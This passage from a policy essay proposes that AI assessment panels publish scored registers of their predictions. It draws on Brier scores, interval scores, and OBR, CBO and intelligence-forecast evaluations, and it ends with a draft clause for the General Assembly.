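Members get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by giving the probability they believe. If they think an event is 70% likely and say 70%, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90% or hedge at 50%, the expected score rises to 0.25.

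Some researchers use a version that adds up the squared gaps for both the event and its opposite, so scores run from 0 to 2. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), for instance, a correct 75% forecast scores 0.125, twice its score under the formula above. A panel has to state which version it uses, or a newspaper could report that the panel's accuracy had halved when only the formula had changed.

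A forecaster can beat 0.25 simply by answering easier questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on coin tosses, but that a person who gives the correct odds of drawing an ace from a shuffled deck will average a much lower score. (They give 0.077, but it should be about 0.071.) The card forecaster scores better without having any more skill. A panel could lower its score in the same way by filling its register with predictions of things that almost everyone expects.

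The register should therefore include a simple reference forecast for each entry, such as one that extends the recent trend. If the reference forecasts for the three events above had been 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, they would have scored 0.08. The panel's score of 0.18 would then look poor, because the trend line would have given governments more accurate forecasts.

The Canadian analysts did well by this kind of standard. They scored 0.074 over 1,514 forecasts, while someone who always gave the events' overall frequency as the forecast would have scored 0.240.

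### Ranges and scenarios

A panel might predict an 80% chance that the best score on some test will be between 60 and 80. If judges treated this as a yes-or-no prediction, the panel could do very well by saying it was nearly certain that the score would be between 0 and 100.

Statisticians have a score that prevents this by penalizing both wide ranges and misses. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2 and divided by the stated chance of a miss. For an 80% range, that means multiplying the distance by ten. As before, a lower score is better. With an outcome of 72, the range of 60–80 scores 20 and a range of 0–100 scores 100. With an outcome of 84, the narrower range scores 20 + 10 × 4, or 60.

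Scenarios without probabilities don't produce a score, but people can still learn from checking them. In July 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published three scenarios for the UK economy after Covid. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares them with the following five years. Economic output stayed between the central scenario and the optimistic one. Inflation was outside the scenarios' range, because the forecasters had used the same inflation path in all three. They expected prices to rise by 7.7% over the whole period, but prices rose by 23.8%.

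An evaluation of AI scenarios should therefore look for assumptions that all of them share. A team could write four careful scenarios for what AI will be able to do but assume in each that computing power will keep getting cheaper. If it became more expensive, all four could be wrong for the same reason.

The OBR's borrowing figure shows why evaluators need to look at the parts of a forecast as well as the total. Under the central scenario, the government would borrow £116 billion in 2024–25. It borrowed £152 billion, which was roughly in line with the scenario as a share of the economy. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and revenue was £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled out.

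The OBR also chose which of its 2020 forecasts to examine. It used the July scenario instead of its official March forecast, which it had prepared before the scale of the pandemic was clear. The choice was sensible, and the OBR put the March comparison in its supplementary tables. A less scrupulous organisation could use the same freedom to leave out its worst forecast, which is another reason to list the entries in advance.

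### When an assumption fails

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, has to assume that current laws will continue. It also leaves out tariff changes that a president has not yet officially announced. It projected $76 billion in customs duties for 2025, but after President Trump raised tariffs, the government collected $195 billion. CBO (2026) therefore reported its projection errors with and without customs duties.

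| Projection of the 2025 deficit | Error with customs duties | Error without customs duties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $214 billion too high | $95 billion too high |
| January 2025 | $101 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

As with climate projections, planners need the unadjusted error, shown in the first column. The second column is better for judging CBO's forecasters, who were not trying to predict tariffs. CBO removes the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed after the projection, but its main results still count the effect of the tariffs as an error, partly because such effects are often hard to separate from other causes.

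That is a good model for AI assessments, but conditional statements need one more rule. Suppose the UN Panel writes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete will grow 37-fold in two years if it keeps doubling every 4.6 months. The 37-fold figure follows arithmetically from the doubling time, so checking it would not test the Panel's judgement. The uncertain part is whether the doubling will continue.

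When a forecast depends on a condition such as "if current trends continue", the Panel should give a probability for that condition and have the judges score it. If the members gave it 60% and the trends did not continue, the entry would score 0.36. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts out of their analysis, which was reasonable for a study of past reports. Exempting such forecasts under a permanent system would encourage authors to attach conditions to all their predictions.

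Other conditional statements also predict a consequence. An example is "If agents can complete month-long software jobs by 2028, companies will hire fewer junior programmers." Judges should score the hiring prediction only if the condition comes true.

Authors will also want to blame misses on unforeseeable events, and sometimes they will be right. The OBR separates unexpected shocks and policy changes from misses that better models, data or assumptions could have prevented, and it labels outright mistakes as errors. An AI panel could use the same categories, but the outside judges should approve the explanation, because authors would otherwise probably blame all their worst misses on unforeseeable events.

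### What should change afterwards

A score is of little use unless the authors change their methods in response. After the energy shock of 2022, the OBR found that it had been about right on the direct effect of energy prices on inflation but had badly underestimated the further effects, particularly as wages rose in response. It changed some of the equations in its short-term model and its assumption about how energy prices feed through to inflation. It could soon apply what it had learned, because energy prices jumped again just before it published its March 2026 forecast.

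This was not a last-minute addition to the process. The OBR's first *Forecast evaluation report* already ended with a chapter on lessons to learn.

The Canadian study produced a correction that was easier to apply. The analysts were too cautious, so events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. When Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability with a more extreme one, such as 90% in place of 75%, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers derived the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. They also warn other organisations to study their own forecasting record before copying it.

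An AI panel with 40 entries a year should be even more careful and wait several years before adjusting its probabilities by formula. It can make smaller changes sooner. For example, if a benchmark result falls far outside the expected range, the members can find out whether they misjudged the models or misunderstood the test. They should then say what they will do differently, or explain why they will change nothing.

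### Would authors stop making testable predictions?

Authors who know that judges will score their predictions might hedge them with "may" and "could". This is probably the most serious objection, because the UN Panel already writes many such hedged sentences without any scoring.

The Canadian reports show that vague language can make many forecasts hard to check. About 16% of the plain forecasts had no numerical probability because their wording was too imprecise. Of those that had one, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

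Mandel and Barnes then included the forecasts without numbers, treating each as a 50% prediction, and the average score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. An AI panel could make this a standing rule, so that a prediction with a clear measure and date but no probability would count as 50%. Members who knew more would then have a reason to give a probability. The Panel should also publish a list of the statements that nobody can test, with a reason for each. One good reason might be that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether people are losing the ability to think for themselves, which the Panel should still be free to discuss.

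The duty would apply to predictions a panel already makes. A related objection is that assessments summarise existing research and are not meant to predict anything. That is true of large parts of both AI reports, and a panel should not have to defend every forecast it cites. If it mentions Daron Acemoglu's productivity estimate, the register can list the estimate under his name. But a panel that tells governments about a risk is making a claim about what could happen to them, and they may spend money because of it.

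It could still avoid the duty by making no predictions. Requiring at least ten entries in the register would prevent that without forcing the members to guess about subjects they know little about. They could pad the register with easy predictions, but readers would notice that the reference forecasts did just as well on those.

### Warnings that work

A simple score will penalize a panel if its warning leads governments to prevent a disaster. Suppose the UN Panel gives a 60% chance that an AI agent will cause a major power cut by the end of 2029. Governments respond by requiring companies to test how well they can contain their agents, and no such power cut happens. The forecast scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 the panel would have scored by saying 50% because it had no idea.

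The Panel could avoid much of this problem by giving two probabilities, perhaps 60% if neither the United States nor the EU requires such tests by the end of 2027, and 30% if either does. Judges would score only the probability whose condition came true. Giving both would also fit the rule against telling governments what to do, because the Panel would only say what it expects to follow from each choice. The OBR cannot do this, because British law requires it to work from the government's actual policies and does not let it consider the effects of alternatives.

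The score still wouldn't show that the testing rule had prevented the power cut, which might not have happened even without the rule. The OBR has a similar problem when it estimates how much a budget affected growth, since nobody can observe the economy without that budget. The Panel therefore shouldn't claim that a warning worked unless the Panel named the policy in advance and has separate evidence that the policy made a difference.

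Most entries won't raise this problem. Few companies will stop improving their models because a UN panel predicted a high test score, and governments will rarely act quickly enough to change an outcome due within a year.

### Small samples and hostile readers

A single year's results are weak evidence of how good a panel's probabilities are. Suppose a panel makes 30 predictions and gives each an 80% chance. If those probabilities are right and the outcomes are unrelated, about 24 of the events should happen, but anything from 20 to 28 would be unsurprising. If the true chance were only 70%, the usual range would be about 16 to 26, so a result of 22 would be consistent with either.

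After ten years and 300 predictions, the usual ranges would be about 226–254 and 194–226, so the difference would be visible. But AI outcomes tend to be correlated, so the Panel might need longer. The Canadian division produced more than 200 usable forecasts a year. The two AI bodies could get closer to that if they used the same format and combined their results.

Until then, the explanations will be more useful than the average score, because they can reveal a problem without a large sample. One example is the OBR's use of the same inflation path in all three scenarios.

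Opponents won't wait for a large sample before criticizing forecasts, though. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) used CBO's latest evaluation to argue that CBO's forecasts "are almost always wrong". Its evidence included a 6% miss on government revenue. Any forecast of a sum in the trillions will be wrong by some amount, and CBO's evaluation gives 6% as its average error on revenue since 1983, so the miss was ordinary despite the tariffs.

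The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, quoted a campaign group that used CBO's "self-audits" to call the agency "wildly incorrect" on major policies. But the group also conceded, based on the same published record, that CBO's routine forecasts had been generally accurate and that its revenue estimates had been too high about as often as too low.

If an organisation has no record of how well it predicts, people will judge it by its most famous mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how Congress held hearings in 2011 on why US intelligence agencies had not foreseen the uprisings in the Arab world. The agencies could not show how well they had predicted other events in the region, because nobody had tracked their accuracy. The IPCC had a similar problem in 2010 over its wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers.

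The timing could still be awkward for the UN Panel. If it publishes a register in May 2027, the first scores will come out in 2028, possibly while the General Assembly is deciding whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. A government that wants to close the Panel would quote the entry with the worst score. The Panel can at least print the reference forecast next to it, so readers can see whether anyone could easily have done better.

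### A duty, a habit or a job for outsiders

An AI panel could start scoring its predictions without anyone's permission. The annual State of AI Report has scored its own since 2018 and publishes a reason for every grade. It also decides what counts as partly right, such as a prediction of the right event at the wrong size. Giving such predictions half a point raises its success rate from 48% to 57%. For example, it predicted that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 US elections. This opposition became a campaign issue, but the report did not find the predicted effect on results, so it gave itself a partial mark. That seems fair, but nobody could have stopped it from giving itself a more generous mark.

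The greater weakness of a voluntary system is that authors can drop it after a bad year. The UK Treasury used to assess the accuracy of the official forecasts itself (*Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes*, 2011). Parliament then gave the duty to the OBR, which has had to publish evaluations through the pandemic and the energy shock, when its forecasts were far off. The duty also gives people a public record of the forecasts' accuracy. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 about the accuracy of the OBR's predictions, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore pointed to the annual evaluation (*Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026).

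Outsiders would be more independent, but they have to work with whatever the authors wrote. Researchers can ask readers to turn vague wording into probabilities, as in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), a study of US intelligence reports. A reply to that study, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, showed that the readers' numbers closely followed their own forecasts. So when a reader takes the UN Panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" to mean 30%, the number may reflect the reader's own forecast more than the Panel's view.

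The best arrangement would require authors to write testable entries and have outside judges decide the results. The UN Panel could put this in its rules of procedure now, and the General Assembly could add it to the Panel's mandate when it reviews the terms of reference. For the AI Safety Report, the UK government could add it to the published procedures. In either case, the requirement should start with the next report. The IPCC's chair has noted that changes to procedure are harder to apply to work already under way, and rewriting old statements as precise predictions would leave too much room for hindsight.

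### A model clause

The UK law sets out the OBR's duty in a single line, which is enough because the OBR's forecasts are mostly numbers with dates attached. An AI panel writes mostly in words, so its clause has to specify what an entry must contain. The law also prevents the Treasury from telling the OBR which methods to use, and that protection is worth copying. The OBR has a legal right to government information, but the UN Panel cannot demand data from companies, so its entries should rely on public evidence wherever possible.

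The General Assembly could adopt the following text. It leaves the scoring formula to the Panel's rules, so that the members can improve the formula without another negotiation.

1. With each annual report, the Panel shall publish a register of the report's predictions, with at least ten entries. Each entry shall give a measure, a source of evidence, a date, a probability, any assumptions and a simple reference forecast.
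2. An outside reviewer shall check that the register is complete. The Panel shall list separately any prediction that it cannot make testable, and give the reason.
3. The Panel shall not change or remove an entry after publication. It may add a newer prediction beside it.
4. At least two judges shall decide the outcomes. National science academies shall nominate them, and no judge may work for the Panel, its secretariat, a government, a donor or a company that the entry concerns.
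5. Each annual report shall include the judges' decisions, the scores for that year and for all years so far, and the scores of the reference forecasts.
6. The Panel shall explain its largest errors, identify any assumptions that failed, and state what it will change as a result or why it will change nothing.
7. Governments, donors and companies may comment on the evaluation, but they may not alter an entry, an outcome or a score.
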